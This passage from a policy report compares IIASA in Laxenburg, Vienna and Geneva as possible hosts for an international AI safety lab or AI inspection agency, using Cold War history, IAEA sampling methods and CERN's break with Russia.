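Under the first administrative rules, every check needed the signature of Raiffa's Soviet deputy, who was often in Moscow, so a payment of $50 could take three weeks. The Ford Foundation gave Raiffa $300,000 to spend as he liked, and the council reimbursed this fund after reviewing his purchases. The IAEA lent temporary offices and staff.

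The institute produced good research fairly quickly. Holling's group modeled outbreaks of the spruce budworm, an insect that damages North American forests, and the work influenced resource management well beyond forestry. A large energy program began in 1973. In the 1980s IIASA built RAINS, a computer model of acid rain that European governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain used from 1986 in negotiations on air pollution. James Vaupel, an American demographer, met the Soviet mathematician Anatoli Yashin at Laxenburg in 1981, and they wrote at least thirteen papers together there.

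The institute's effect on relations between the governments is much harder to find. McDonald judged the institute a success but saw little evidence that what individuals learned about the other side regularly reached policymakers. Solly Zuckerman, the British science adviser who had chaired much of the planning, wrote in his 1988 memoirs that "so far there is little to boast about" on East–West understanding.

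Recruitment is no longer a problem. IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports more than 3,000 applications for 30 vacancies. The institute employed 470 people of 61 nationalities during the year, equivalent to about 362 full-time posts, and had an income of €33.2 million.

### Spies with nothing to steal

IIASA's main defense against espionage was to do no confidential research. Raiffa kept no confidential files and never locked his office. The director's control over hiring also made it harder for an intelligence service to place someone there than at other Vienna organizations, where governments had more say over appointments.

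Staff still suspected several colleagues, from both West and East, of spying. Raiffa left them alone, which dismayed American officials. The suspected Soviet and Eastern European agents were probably there mostly to watch their own countrymen. Several Eastern researchers asked Raiffa about defecting, and he talked them out of it because defections would probably have ended the institute.

The damage to IIASA came from publicity about alleged spying. In 1981 the British magazine *Now!* accused Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official who ran the institute's external relations, of involvement in spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it, resigned at once and went home. Whether the Soviets seriously misused the institute remains disputed. According to McDonald, some people who knew the classified American evidence thought it plainly justified cutting off support, while others thought it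 was an embarrassment to US intelligence.

### How American membership survived Reagan

Ronald Reagan's administration had little interest in building ties with Moscow. In 1981 it proposed halving the NSF's budget for international programs, and the NSF chose to drop IIASA, citing other priorities, poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration cut it again for 1983, this time also citing national security, and Congress left that judgment to the president. In March 1982 the White House confirmed that it was withdrawing all support, partly to punish Moscow over martial law in Poland.

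The National Academy of Sciences announced that it would leave at the end of the year. The members were not governments, so another American organization could take its place. Raiffa approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society near Boston, which became the US member on January 1, 1983. It raised $1.15 million that year, 57% of the American dues, from foundations and companies. The Soviet Union kept paying its 1982 share of $1.92 million.

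The Soviet Union nearly left too. Soviet officials reasonably asked why they should pay when the United States did not, and senior officials had already decided to withdraw when Gvishiani organized a campaign against it. He eventually won over Yuri Andropov, who would soon become Soviet leader. Britain's Royal Society did leave, and nobody found the money to replace it.

By its own account, the American Academy kept raising private funds for about a decade. From the mid-1980s the government would consider paying for individual projects, but security reviews made each proposal take more than a year. In late 1989, with communist governments falling across Eastern Europe, American officials concluded that security was no longer an obstacle. President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States would take part again, partly because he wanted more research on climate change.

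McDonald argues that IIASA would have been much less likely to survive those seven years if the two superpowers had been its only members. That seems right, because other countries kept the institute running and their presence gave each superpower a reason not to leave first.

### Who belongs today

The United States and China both belong to IIASA. They were among its 19 members at the end of 2025, along with Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and IIASA's *United States of America* page still listed American membership in November 2026. China, which was not a founder, is represented by the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The foundation's president confirmed in December 2025 that China would upgrade its membership from 2026, which in practice means paying twice as much.

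The American commitment is modest but fairly secure. In August 2025 the NSF awarded IIASA about $4.2 million over five years to cover US membership contributions, according to the grants database HigherGov. That is roughly $840,000 a year, less than half of what the Soviet Union paid in 1982, even without adjusting for inflation. The NSF has also replaced the National Academy as the American member. Although IIASA does much climate research, it was not on President Trump's January 2026 withdrawal list. Being small and nongovernmental may have helped it escape notice.

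After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, IIASA kept both countries' academies as members. Its director signed a letter in *Nature* supporting continued scientific ties, according to IIASA's *Pleas for peace*. But IIASA has little contact with Russia. From 2021 to 2025, people from Russia joined IIASA events 38 times and visited 13 times, according to IIASA's *Russian Federation* dashboard. The American figures were 264 and 94. Without earlier figures, it is hard to know how much of the gap is due to the war.

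Funding is the more immediate worry. Membership contributions fell from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025, presumably in part because Brazil and Indonesia left in 2024. Contracts and grants now provide 71% of income, although the founders wanted project-specific funding to stay below a quarter. The institute ranks disruption from outside political and financial decisions as its greatest risk.

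### What an AI safety lab could copy

Nongovernmental membership is probably the most useful idea to borrow. A US–Chinese lab could face a problem over Taiwan similar to the one the Laxenburg institute faced over East Germany. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Beijing would not accept it as a state. Academies and universities could join without settling that question. American membership could also pass to a private body if a later president lost interest. But such a lab would probably lack the treaty protections of an intergovernmental one, and it could not oblige any government or company to give it access.

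Short contracts would suit AI researchers too, since many could take a year's leave but few would move abroad for a career. The pay supplements would have to be far larger, because Raiffa was competing with universities in the 1970s, whereas an AI lab would be competing with the richest technology companies.

RAINS is an encouraging example of what such a lab might produce. Governments that distrusted each other used the same model because their scientists could examine how it worked. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems might gain acceptance in a similar way if both sides could inspect the tests.

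The open-door policy is much harder to copy. A lab could publish its research on models that anyone can download, and leave its office unlocked. It could not be that open with a company's unreleased model or a newly discovered way to make a model help with a cyberattack. To hold these, it would need guards, security checks and locked rooms, and each government would want to know who had access.

American motives have also changed. In 1972 the Americans believed they were ahead in systems analysis and were happy to teach it, because they hoped that better management and more contact with the West would soften the Soviet system. Few people in Washington now want to improve China's AI in the hope that this would soften the Chinese system.

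Even IIASA had some trouble over computers. In 1970 the Soviets hinted that they might join only if the institute was exempt from the American embargo on computer exports to their country. The Americans ignored the hint, and the Soviets dropped the matter. In the 1980s IIASA changed its international computer connections, and the two sides later clarified the American restrictions on its equipment. The institute survived these problems because its researchers could do useful work on modest machines.

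An AI lab would have much less room to compromise. IIASA bought 513 megawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 60 kilowatts. A single rack of advanced AI servers can draw more than that, and a safety lab that trained or tested large models would need many such racks. Washington could stop the chips from leaving the factory, even if Austria welcomed the lab.

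## Vienna, host of the nuclear agencies

IIASA avoided trouble in Laxenburg largely because it held no secrets. But the IAEA, across the city, has protected other governments' nuclear secrets since 1957. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA one day. Vienna is the obvious place for such an agency.

### Neutrality in exchange for withdrawal

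American, Soviet, British and French troops occupied Austria from 1945. On April 15, 1955, an Austrian delegation in Moscow promised that the country would become neutral on the Swiss model. That promise cleared the way for the State Treaty a month later and for the four armies to leave, as the Austrian diplomat Helmut Tichy recounts in *Austria's Permanent Neutrality*. Parliament passed the neutrality law on October 26, the first day without foreign troops.

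In the *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955), Austria declares its permanent neutrality "of her own free will", undertakes to defend it, and promises never to join a military alliance or allow foreign bases. Neutrality was in fact a condition for ending the occupation, but Austria put the commitment in its own constitution instead of the State Treaty so that the four occupying powers would have no treaty right to police it.

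Austria soon moved away from the Swiss model. It joined the United Nations that December, whereas Switzerland did not join until 2002, and Austrian governments sought international organizations to host.

### What European Union membership changed

Austria joined the European Union in 1995 and amended its constitution so that it could take part in the common foreign policy, including economic sanctions. It has applied all the EU's sanctions on Russia since 2022. Its ministers describe the country as militarily neutral but not politically neutral.

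EU sanctions need the agreement of every member government, so Austria can in principle veto them. It has used this power mainly to bargain. In December 2023 it held up a package of sanctions until Ukraine suspended Raiffeisen, an Austrian bank with a large Russian business, from a list of companies that Ukraine called sponsors of the war. Austria then voted for the package.

The EU has also restricted trade with some Chinese companies for supplying Russia's arms industry, and Austrian customs officers enforce those restrictions. Beijing may still see Austria as one of the friendlier EU governments. The Straits Times' *Austria toughening espionage law to address Vienna's 'den of spies' image* (2026) links to another Straits Times story, headlined "China seeks Austria's help in easing China-EU tensions".

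EU technology rules would also apply to those who work with a new body, if not always to the body itself. The AI Act is probably a small problem, because it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Export controls are a bigger problem, because EU law treats emailing controlled software or technical data out of the Union as an export. A researcher in Vienna who shared such material with a colleague in Beijing might therefore need a license. A headquarters agreement could shield the staff from prosecution, but the companies supplying the lab would still have to obey the rules. In 1972 Austria could offer IIASA generous customs terms on its own authority, but today only the EU can grant some of the exemptions a lab would want.

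### Why the IAEA went to Vienna

In March 1956 Willard Libby, a chemist on the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting the agency in New York City, according to the commission's *Agenda Planning Session* (1956). Soon afterwards the commission agreed to press for a site in the United States, with Geneva as its second choice.

Austrian diplomats had begun collecting support that same month. By late May they had won over India, the Soviet bloc and many Western European governments, and Vienna was "far in the lead", according to the State Department's *Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA*, a confidential memo by the diplomat C. Burke Elbrick. Geneva was the only other city mentioned favorably. Its supporters pointed to its technical facilities, and it also seemed acceptable to Moscow. Elbrick thought opposing Vienna would probably fail and would do considerable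 political damage.

Elbrick expected the Austrian ambassador to make several arguments. The United States had put more than a billion dollars into Austria since the war, and an agency there might help the country stay independent. If Washington opposed Vienna, the Soviets could claim that the West had abandoned Austria. Agreeing would also let the Americans save their quarrels with the Soviets and Indians for harder questions. Elbrick advised his superiors to concede that many of these points were valid.

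Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro were also candidates, according to *History of the IAEA* by David Fischer, a former IAEA official. Fischer writes that choosing a neutral city between the two blocs also had a practical purpose, because the founders expected the agency to store large amounts of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. A conference in New York endorsed Vienna that autumn.

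Austria had its own reason for wanting an international organization in Vienna. Heinz Haymerle, a foreign ministry official, explained at a private lunch years later that Austria had disappeared from the map before the Second World War and nobody except Mexico had noticed. He said that with an international organization in Vienna, someone would notice if it happened again.

The Americans gave way because they cared more about the agency's powers, which they were negotiating at the same time, than about its location. Washington might do the same over an AI agency, if it wanted one. Beijing's preferences are harder to infer from this history, because Taiwan's government then held China's seat and the People's Republic joined the IAEA only in 1984.

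The IAEA never kept a large uranium stockpile in Vienna. When it finally opened a reserve of low-enriched uranium in 2019, it chose a site in Kazakhstan. An AI body could similarly base its diplomats in one country and keep its most sensitive equipment, such as chips, in another.

### What has gathered there

The IAEA began in the Grand Hotel on the Ringstrasse. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) recounts a legend that the agency's laboratories were in a basement kitchen and that visitors reached the safeguards department through the laundry room. In 1967 the agency's board accepted Austria's offer of a site and a building beside the Danube. In *New Headquarters Beside the Danube*, the IAEA promised the building for the early 1970s, but the complex, now the Vienna International Centre, opened in 1979. The UN organizations there pay a token rent.

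The UN moved units from New York and Geneva to fill the Vienna International Centre, according to the United Nations Office at Vienna's *History of the Vienna International Centre*. Vienna now also has the UN offices on drugs and crime and on outer space, as well as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a forum that includes both the United States and Russia. OPEC, the oil exporters' group, moved there from Geneva in 1965.

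*A-Test Ban Body* (The Press, 1959) reports that American, Soviet and British diplomats jointly asked Austria in July 1959 to host a body to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, and that Austria agreed. The three powers had chosen the city before agreeing on a treaty, and their talks failed to produce such a body. A test-ban organization did not open in Vienna until 1997, when the preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) was set up there.

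The CTBTO's network will have 337 stations and laboratories around the world when it is complete, and most are already working. The network detects underground, underwater and atmospheric explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. Analysts in Vienna process the data and send it to every member state. The United States and China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, so it has never entered into force and the organization cannot yet carry out on-site inspections. An AI agency might also start with remote monitoring that governments tolerate before they accept inspectors.

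Vienna also hosts the secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, including some computing equipment. The arrangement is less neutral than the nuclear agencies because the United States is a member and China is not.

Vienna already has a strong base of diplomats and related organizations. The United States and China both have permanent missions to the organizations there, separate from their embassies. The missions' staff include people who spend their careers arguing about inspection rights. The IAEA also employs a few hundred inspectors, and many former inspectors stay in the city.

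### How a sample travels to Seibersdorf

The IAEA calls its checks on nuclear material safeguards, and some of the evidence for them comes from dust. A plant that enriches uranium releases tiny particles that settle on its pipes and floors, and they are very hard to clean away completely. The IAEA analyzes them through its laboratories at Seibersdorf, a village about 35 kilometers southeast of Vienna. A typical sample goes through six steps:

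1. Technicians in a filtered clean room at Seibersdorf pack kits of cotton cloths, gloves and plastic bags. The clean room keeps out stray uranium that could make an innocent plant look guilty.
2. At the plant, inspectors wipe surfaces with several cloths and seal them in bags, while officials from the inspected country watch.
3. The sealed bags go to Seibersdorf. Staff there record them, measure their radioactivity and replace the name of the site with a code.
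4. Seibersdorf keeps some of the cloths and sends others to partner laboratories. There are more than twenty of these in about a dozen countries, including the United States and Russia. The partners do not know which country a cloth came from.
5. Analysts find individual uranium particles, often about a thousandth of a millimeter across, and measure how much of each is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In natural uranium the share is 0.7%. Most power reactors use 3% to 5%, and weapons use about 90%.
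6. The results return to the IAEA, whose analysts compare them with what the country has declared. If they do not match, the agency asks for an explanation.

In January 2023, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples at Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant. Iran had declared enrichment up to 60%, but some particles were enriched to 83.7%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations in the process. After several months of questions, the agency concluded that the information it had was not inconsistent with that explanation. The samples showed that something unusual had happened, but diplomats and engineers had to work out what it meant.

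### What an AI inspection agency could reuse

Blind testing is the easiest part to copy. If both powers worried that a test of a model's dangerous abilities might be rigged, the agency could have several laboratories run the same test without telling them whose model it was. It could also slip in models with known abilities, much as nuclear laboratories check their instruments against samples of known composition. Hiding a model's origin would be harder than hiding a cloth's, because a chatbot's style and what it says about its maker often reveal where it came from.

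The seals, custody records and checks against declarations used in nuclear inspections would also work for AI. A company could declare how many chips it has and what it is using them for, and inspectors could count the chips and check electricity use.

AI inspections have no good equivalent of the cloth. An analyst can learn a great deal from a few particles of uranium, which are worthless to a thief. The matching evidence from an AI company might be a copy of its model, which is what the company most wants to protect, so sending it to twenty partner laboratories would be reckless. Software also leaves fewer traces than uranium, because an operator can delete a file in seconds.

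The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way round some of this in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, a short code that anyone with the model can calculate but that can't be used to reconstruct it. The company would later hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of the training to check that the fingerprints matched. The rerun would still need confidential data and some powerful chips, so it would have to happen in a facility that the company, its government and the rival government all trusted. Seibersdorf plays a similar role for uranium, though the secrets it handles are far less valuable.

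The nuclear comparison has a more basic weakness: the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, only offered to put some of their civilian facilities under safeguards, as Fischer notes, and the agency visits few of them. An AI agency would have to do its most important work in the two countries with the least experience of such inspections.

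Governments can also veto individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, most of them European. An AI agreement would need to limit that right, or each power might reject anyone skilled enough to detect a violation.

### Spying

Austrian law has long been lenient toward foreign spies. Under the criminal code, anyone who runs or supports a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria" faces up to five years in prison, according to ABC News' *Austria tightens laws against spying to protect the international organizations it hosts* (2026). Spying on another country or an international organization is not explicitly a crime, though the code bans running a military intelligence service for a foreign power. A Russian officer who bribed an IAEA employee for documents could therefore argue that he had not harmed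 Austria.

Spying is an old trade in Vienna and at times a local joke. In an interview collected by ADST, an American diplomatic oral history project, the interviewer recalled guessing that intelligence work made up 5% of Austria's national income, with both sides paying "for the same false information".

On November 11, 2026, the government presented a bill that would punish spying against Austria with up to ten years in prison. Spying against the EU or an international organization based in Austria would become a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. The bill would also punish both the recruiter and the recruit, including "throwaway agents" who do a single job, such as photographing a building, often without knowing for whom, according to News.at's *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz* (2026). The bill went out for several weeks of review and still needs parliament's approval.

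It may not pass soon. A justice minister announced a similar plan in 2024, but the parties in that government never agreed on a text. Newspapers were reporting on the present coalition's draft by April 2026, and Heute's *Trotz Spionage-Warnung* (2026) reported in August that the draft was stuck in talks within the government.

The draft's scope could matter to a laboratory. An opposition speaker in the upper house, the Bundesrat (2026), objected in April that the draft would cover acts merely capable of creating a danger of harm. If the final law is that broad, a Chinese or American scientist who routinely reports to an institute at home would want to know which reports could count as spying.

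Enforcement has meanwhile become stricter. Austria expelled four Russian diplomats in October 2026, bringing the total since 2020 to 18, according to The Straits Times. Some had worked at Russia's missions to the UN and the OSCE, and an AI agency would provide the same kind of cover. Foreign Minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger said the government had refused visas to 63 diplomats since March 2025. Russia has also taken down three antenna installations at its embassy. Even if the bill passes, expulsion will remain the main remedy against diplomats, since immunity protects them from prosecution.

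Austria's own security service has been part of the problem. Egisto Ott, a former official of the domestic intelligence agency, went on trial in Vienna on charges that included spying for Russia to Austria's detriment. The indictment runs to 172 pages, according to Vindobona's *Is the End of Vienna as a “Spy Haven” in Sight?*. Police raided the agency in 2018 under an interior minister from the Freedom Party, after which Western services became warier of sharing intelligence with Austria. The government replaced the agency in 2021.

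Concerns about Vienna extend beyond Russia. In 2004 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had intercepted dozens of phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats, while American officials looked for grounds to remove him. Chinese negotiators will be aware of this. Inspected states can also stop cooperating without proof of a leak. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iranian officials accused the agency of helping the attackers.

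Vienna's security against spying is therefore poor, though it is improving. The IAEA has worked there for almost seventy years because it accepts that others are listening and protects its most sensitive files accordingly. An AI inspection agency could probably do the same. A lab holding unreleased models would take a much bigger risk, because a single successful theft could expose them.

### Entry, arrest and outside pressure

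Staff from both powers can work in Vienna without much difficulty. Headquarters agreements normally require the host to admit the organization's officials, and Austria has admitted American, Soviet and Chinese staff through long periods of bad relations. Austria does use its discretion over diplomats, however, as the refused visas show.

Extradition is more delicate. Austrian police arrested the Ukrainian businessman Dmytro Firtash in Vienna in March 2014 at the request of the United States, which wanted to try him for bribery. His lawyers fought extradition in court, and more than a decade later Austria had still not sent him. The case might be relevant to a Chinese researcher because it shows that Austria will arrest someone at the request of the United States, but that its courts do not automatically grant US requests.

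American pressure can work faster through the banks. In 2024 the US Treasury warned Raiffeisen that it could lose access to the American financial system because of its business in Russia, and the bank dropped a planned deal involving assets linked to a sanctioned Russian billionaire, without any court being involved. Washington could give a bank a similar warning about a company supplying an AI lab.

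China has less direct leverage over Austria. Austria trades far more with its European neighbors than with China, and a Chinese attempt to punish it would soon become a dispute with the whole EU. This protects Austria but does little to reassure China, which would see it as partly bound by EU decisions.

Domestic politics could also change how other governments see Austria. The Freedom Party, which opposes the sanctions on Russia and favors stricter neutrality, won the most votes in the 2024 election, although three other parties formed the government. A government it led might look more neutral to Moscow and Beijing but less reliable to Washington.

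### Research and computing

Austria has good AI researchers, but few of them work on the largest models. The Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), in Klosterneuburg just outside Vienna, has strong machine learning groups, including Dan Alistarh's, which helped develop a widely used method for compressing language models so that they run on fewer chips. The University of Vienna and the Vienna University of Technology have expertise in data science, logic and computer security. The country's best-known AI researcher, Sepp Hochreiter, is in Linz, nearly two hours west. He co-invented the LSTM, a type of neural network that dominated language processing before the current generation of models.

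Austria's computing capacity is modest. MUSICA, a public supercomputer shared between Vienna, Linz and Innsbruck, has roughly a thousand Nvidia H100 chips, while the biggest companies use hundreds of thousands of chips. In 2025 the EU chose Austria as a site for one of its "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with support for companies and researchers. Vienna also put itself forward for one of the much larger "gigafactories". Even if Vienna won a gigafactory, a lab with Chinese members could not count on using it, because the EU built the program to strengthen European industry.

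In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 close partners, not including Austria, buy advanced AI chips with few limits. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it.

Austria led the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and hosted a large conference on them in Vienna the following April. It does not appear to have publicly bid for a global AI agency or lab, which is a little surprising given how hard it lobbied in 1956.

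### An inspection site or a lab site

Vienna is probably the best of the four cities for an inspection agency. A new agency could hire people there who have already negotiated access to sensitive plants and written reports that hostile governments scrutinized. It would do much of its work at data centers abroad, so Austria's shortage of chips would matter little at first. It would still have to recruit computer scientists, because the chemists at Seibersdorf cannot audit a training run, but it would need dozens or hundreds of them rather than thousands.

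A lab would benefit much less from being in Vienna. MUSICA is large enough for useful research on how smaller, openly available models work, and a joint team could start there within a year if the EU and the universities agreed. Testing or training frontier models would require a new cluster, American permission for the chips, and salaries high enough to attract people from London or San Francisco, and the organizations near the IAEA couldn't help with any of these.

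## Geneva, host of CERN and the UN's AI talks

CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, has given scientists from rival countries the use of some of the most expensive scientific equipment in the world, whereas IIASA gave them offices and modest computers. About two dozen countries fund and govern CERN. Neither the United States nor China is a full member, but physicists from both work there.

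### Four sites and a referendum

European governments began planning CERN around 1950, partly because they feared that their physicists would leave for America. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, suggested Geneva in 1951, according to Genève internationale's *CERN*. But Niels Bohr, one of Europe's most eminent physicists, wanted the laboratory in Copenhagen. France then offered Longjumeau, near Paris, and the Netherlands offered the area around Arnhem, which the war had badly damaged.

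Delegates chose between the four sites at a four-day meeting in Amsterdam in October 1952. They soon agreed that all four met the technical requirements, so the rest of the meeting was about politics. According to *CERN* (2024), a history from Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics, some delegates found Copenhagen cold, distant and too much Bohr's territory, and the British decided that it was too close to Russia. Denmark withdrew on condition that Copenhagen became the center for theoretical work. France dropped out mainly because many delegations wanted a smaller, less dominant host.

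That left Geneva, which the French and Italians supported, and Arnhem, which the British, the Germans and the northern countries preferred. Jan Hendrik Bannier, a Dutch delegate, said thirty years later that the French would have walked out if the fight had gone on much longer. The Netherlands gave way, and the minutes recorded a unanimous decision.

CERN's *Where to build?* attributes the choice of Geneva to the city's central location, Swiss neutrality during the war and the international organizations already there. These reasons are plausible, but Bannier's account suggests that French determination mattered at least as much. Neutrality seems to have been one advantage among several, as it was at Laxenburg.

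The choice then faced a local vote. The Geneva branch of the Workers' Party, the Swiss communists, collected 7,634 signatures for an initiative to keep the laboratory out of the canton, and complained that the Soviet Union had no part in the project. Other opponents feared for Swiss neutrality. William Rappard, who had helped bring the League of Nations to Geneva in 1920, asked whether Nazi Germany would have respected Swiss territory if Switzerland had shared such an institute with it. On June 28, 1953, voters rejected the initiative by 16,539 to 7,332, according to CERN. Genève internationale lists 16,528 votes against it.

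The federal government signed the CERN convention the next month, after being assured that the research would be strictly scientific and that CERN would publish all its results. An AI safety lab that held companies' unreleased models could not promise to publish everything. The lab might still face a public vote, because Swiss citizens can force one on many cantonal and federal decisions. Opponents would find it easy to campaign against a data center that used as much electricity as a town.

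### Soviet and Chinese physicists

Soviet scientists met CERN staff at a UN conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955, and their delegation informally proposed joining. CERN refused, probably because it had stopped admitting members for at least two years. The Soviet ministry responsible for nuclear weapons also opposed joining. One of its deputy ministers, Boris Vannikov, warned that paying for CERN's equipment would not guarantee access to it if there were "possible complications". *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* interprets this as doubt about whether Switzerland would stay neutral. In 1956 the Soviet Union founded its own international institute at Dubna, north of Moscow, with ten other socialist countries, including China.

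In December 1959 CERN's member states approved staff exchanges with the laboratory at Dubna, provided they were reciprocal, according to CERN's archives. The Swiss government agreed to grant visas, and three physicists from Dubna arrived the following summer for six months.

A larger project began in 1967, when a new Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov was about to become the most powerful in the world. CERN agreed to supply equipment for extracting and separating its particle beams, and mixed teams of Soviet and CERN scientists would build and test the equipment and run experiments. The United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris. Swiss officials helped CERN get the equipment to Serpukhov by interpreting the rules generously and letting CERN declare its own shipments. They thought an earlier shipment to Dubna should get a license easily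 because CERN had done so much work on it that foreign parts made up only a small share of its value.

Swiss goodwill was not enough for Serpukhov, however, because CERN also needed permission from the countries that had supplied restricted parts. According to Hof and colleagues, the European governments agreed, but the United States blocked a laser and some similar equipment, and the Soviet staff had to find replacements. Britain and the United States quarrelled more seriously over British computers for Serpukhov, and the United States accepted the sale only with safeguards on how the institute used the computers.

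Those safeguards might be a useful precedent for AI chips. The Swiss argument about small shares of value would be much less useful today, because American rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

Chinese physicists first visited CERN in July 1973, during the Cultural Revolution, and a CERN group went to China two years later. The Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a memorandum with the laboratory in 1981, and the Chinese government signed its own agreement in 2004. Chinese institutes have since joined all four main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, and CERN's *China* listed 367 users from the country in 2020. Physicists from Taiwanese universities work on some of the same experiments. CERN has been able to include both groups because it deals with institutes as well as governments, and because particle physics has few immediate military uses.

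### The break with Russia

Vannikov's warning about paying for equipment and then losing access came true in 2024, after Russian institutes had helped build CERN's experiments for decades. One detector contains brass from more than a million old Soviet naval shell casings, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

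The CERN Council, where each member country has two representatives, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. In December 2023, it decided not to renew the laboratory's five-year agreements with Russia and Belarus. CERN (2023) announced that cooperation would end on June 27, 2024 for Belarus and on November 30, 2024 for Russia. Scientists with Russian or Belarusian passports could stay if they worked for an institute elsewhere.

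About 90 scientists found new employers in Europe or the United States. Others, including some who had been at CERN for years, faced losing their visas. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, though they kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. The laboratory and its partners had to replace Russian contributions of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year and promised Russian equipment worth 50 million francs.

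Switzerland was one of many members that took part in this council decision, but it enforced the decision at its border because the scientists' visas depended on their link to CERN.

CERN's council kept one Russian link, its cooperation with the Dubna institute, after a proposal to end it failed to win a two-thirds majority in June 2024. Many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed the proposal, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. Dubna gets nearly 80% of its budget from Russia but is formally an international organization, so its scientists could continue their existing projects at CERN while those from Russian institutes could not.

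Russia was never a full member of CERN, so it had no vote on its own exclusion, and its agreement expired on a fixed date. In an AI lab, China would presumably want full membership and a voting threshold high enough to stop the United States and its allies from removing it. The United States would want similar protection. But if either power could block any exclusion, the lab would have trouble punishing one of them for stealing a model.

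### Neutrality with sanctions

Swiss neutrality is much older than Austria's. It goes back to 1516, according to New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026), and the European powers recognized it in 1815. The constitution has included neutrality since 1848, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* notes, but does not define it. It makes parliament and the Federal Council, the seven-member government, responsible for preserving neutrality, so governments have had considerable freedom to decide what neutrality requires.

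In practice, Switzerland treats weapons and trade differently. It does not sell arms to countries at war, and in 2022 it stopped Germany from passing Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. But a 2002 law lets the government adopt economic sanctions imposed by the UN, the OSCE or Switzerland's main trading partners. On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia. It had at first planned only to stop people from using Switzerland to evade them.

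Switzerland is not an EU member, so unlike Austria it can choose which EU sanctions to adopt. In March 2022, for example, it declined to copy the EU's ban on two Russian state broadcasters.

An initiative by the group Pro Switzerland would have taken away much of this freedom. It would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution and barred cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. It would also have prohibited sanctions against countries at war unless the UN had imposed them, though Switzerland could still have acted against sanctions evasion. The Swiss People's Party, the largest in the country, was the only party to support the initiative, which the Russian government also praised.

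On September 27, 2026, 70.1% of voters and every canton rejected the initiative. Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said this was not a vote against neutrality, and that the government would keep deciding on sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

### Russia stays away, then returns

Russia was content with Geneva as a venue before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Biden and Putin met there in June 2021, and Swiss foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said the summit was good for the credibility of "a small, neutral state", according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-Russia Summit*.

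A year later, Putin's envoy for Syria said Geneva had lost its neutral status and demanded a new venue for UN-backed talks on the Syrian constitution, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*Russia no longer sees Geneva as suitable venue for intra-Syrian dialogue*). The Syrian government, a Russian ally, pulled out of the session due on July 25, 2022, reportedly for the same reason. A UN spokesman defended Swiss neutrality (The New Arab, *UN envoy*), but the talks did not resume before the Syrian government fell in December 2024. The Russian Mission in Geneva (2023) also complained that the end of direct flights had made travel much harder.

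American and Russian officials had usually discussed compliance with New START, their last nuclear arms treaty, in Geneva. In late 2022 they planned to meet in Cairo instead, but the change of venue was evidently not enough to save the meeting, which Russia called off a day before it was due to start (Bugos, 2022, *Russia Delays Meeting on New START*). In June 2024 Russia also asked to move the long-running talks on the South Caucasus out of Switzerland, although it had just attended the 61st round in Geneva and made the request at a briefing there, according to TASS's *Discussions on South Caucasus need to be moved out of Switzerland* (2024).

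In May 2025 an unnamed source ruled out Geneva for direct talks between Russia and Ukraine because Switzerland had "lost its neutrality", according to TASS's *Geneva not to be venue for second round of Russia-Ukraine negotiations*. The two sides met in Istanbul, but in February 2026 Russian negotiators came to Geneva for talks with Ukraine and the United States. The United States had pushed for the city, according to Kyiv Post's *Geneva Venue Signals Western Shift as Russia-Ukraine Talks Return from Middle East*.

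The talks ended after two days without significant progress. Russia's ambassador said his government still did not consider Switzerland neutral, and the Kremlin said the parties had chosen Geneva because it suited their schedules, according to TASS's *Russia still views Switzerland as not neutral*.

Russia's objection therefore seems partly real and partly a bargaining tool. It hurt the Syrian talks, but Russia set it aside when the United States wanted to meet in Geneva. Russia also kept its mission to the UN there and stayed in the UN's technical agencies. A government loses little by refusing to attend a meeting, but if it leaves an organization it loses votes, staff posts and information. So a permanent AI body might survive a quarrel between a member and the host country that would stop a series of talks.

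### What China seems to think

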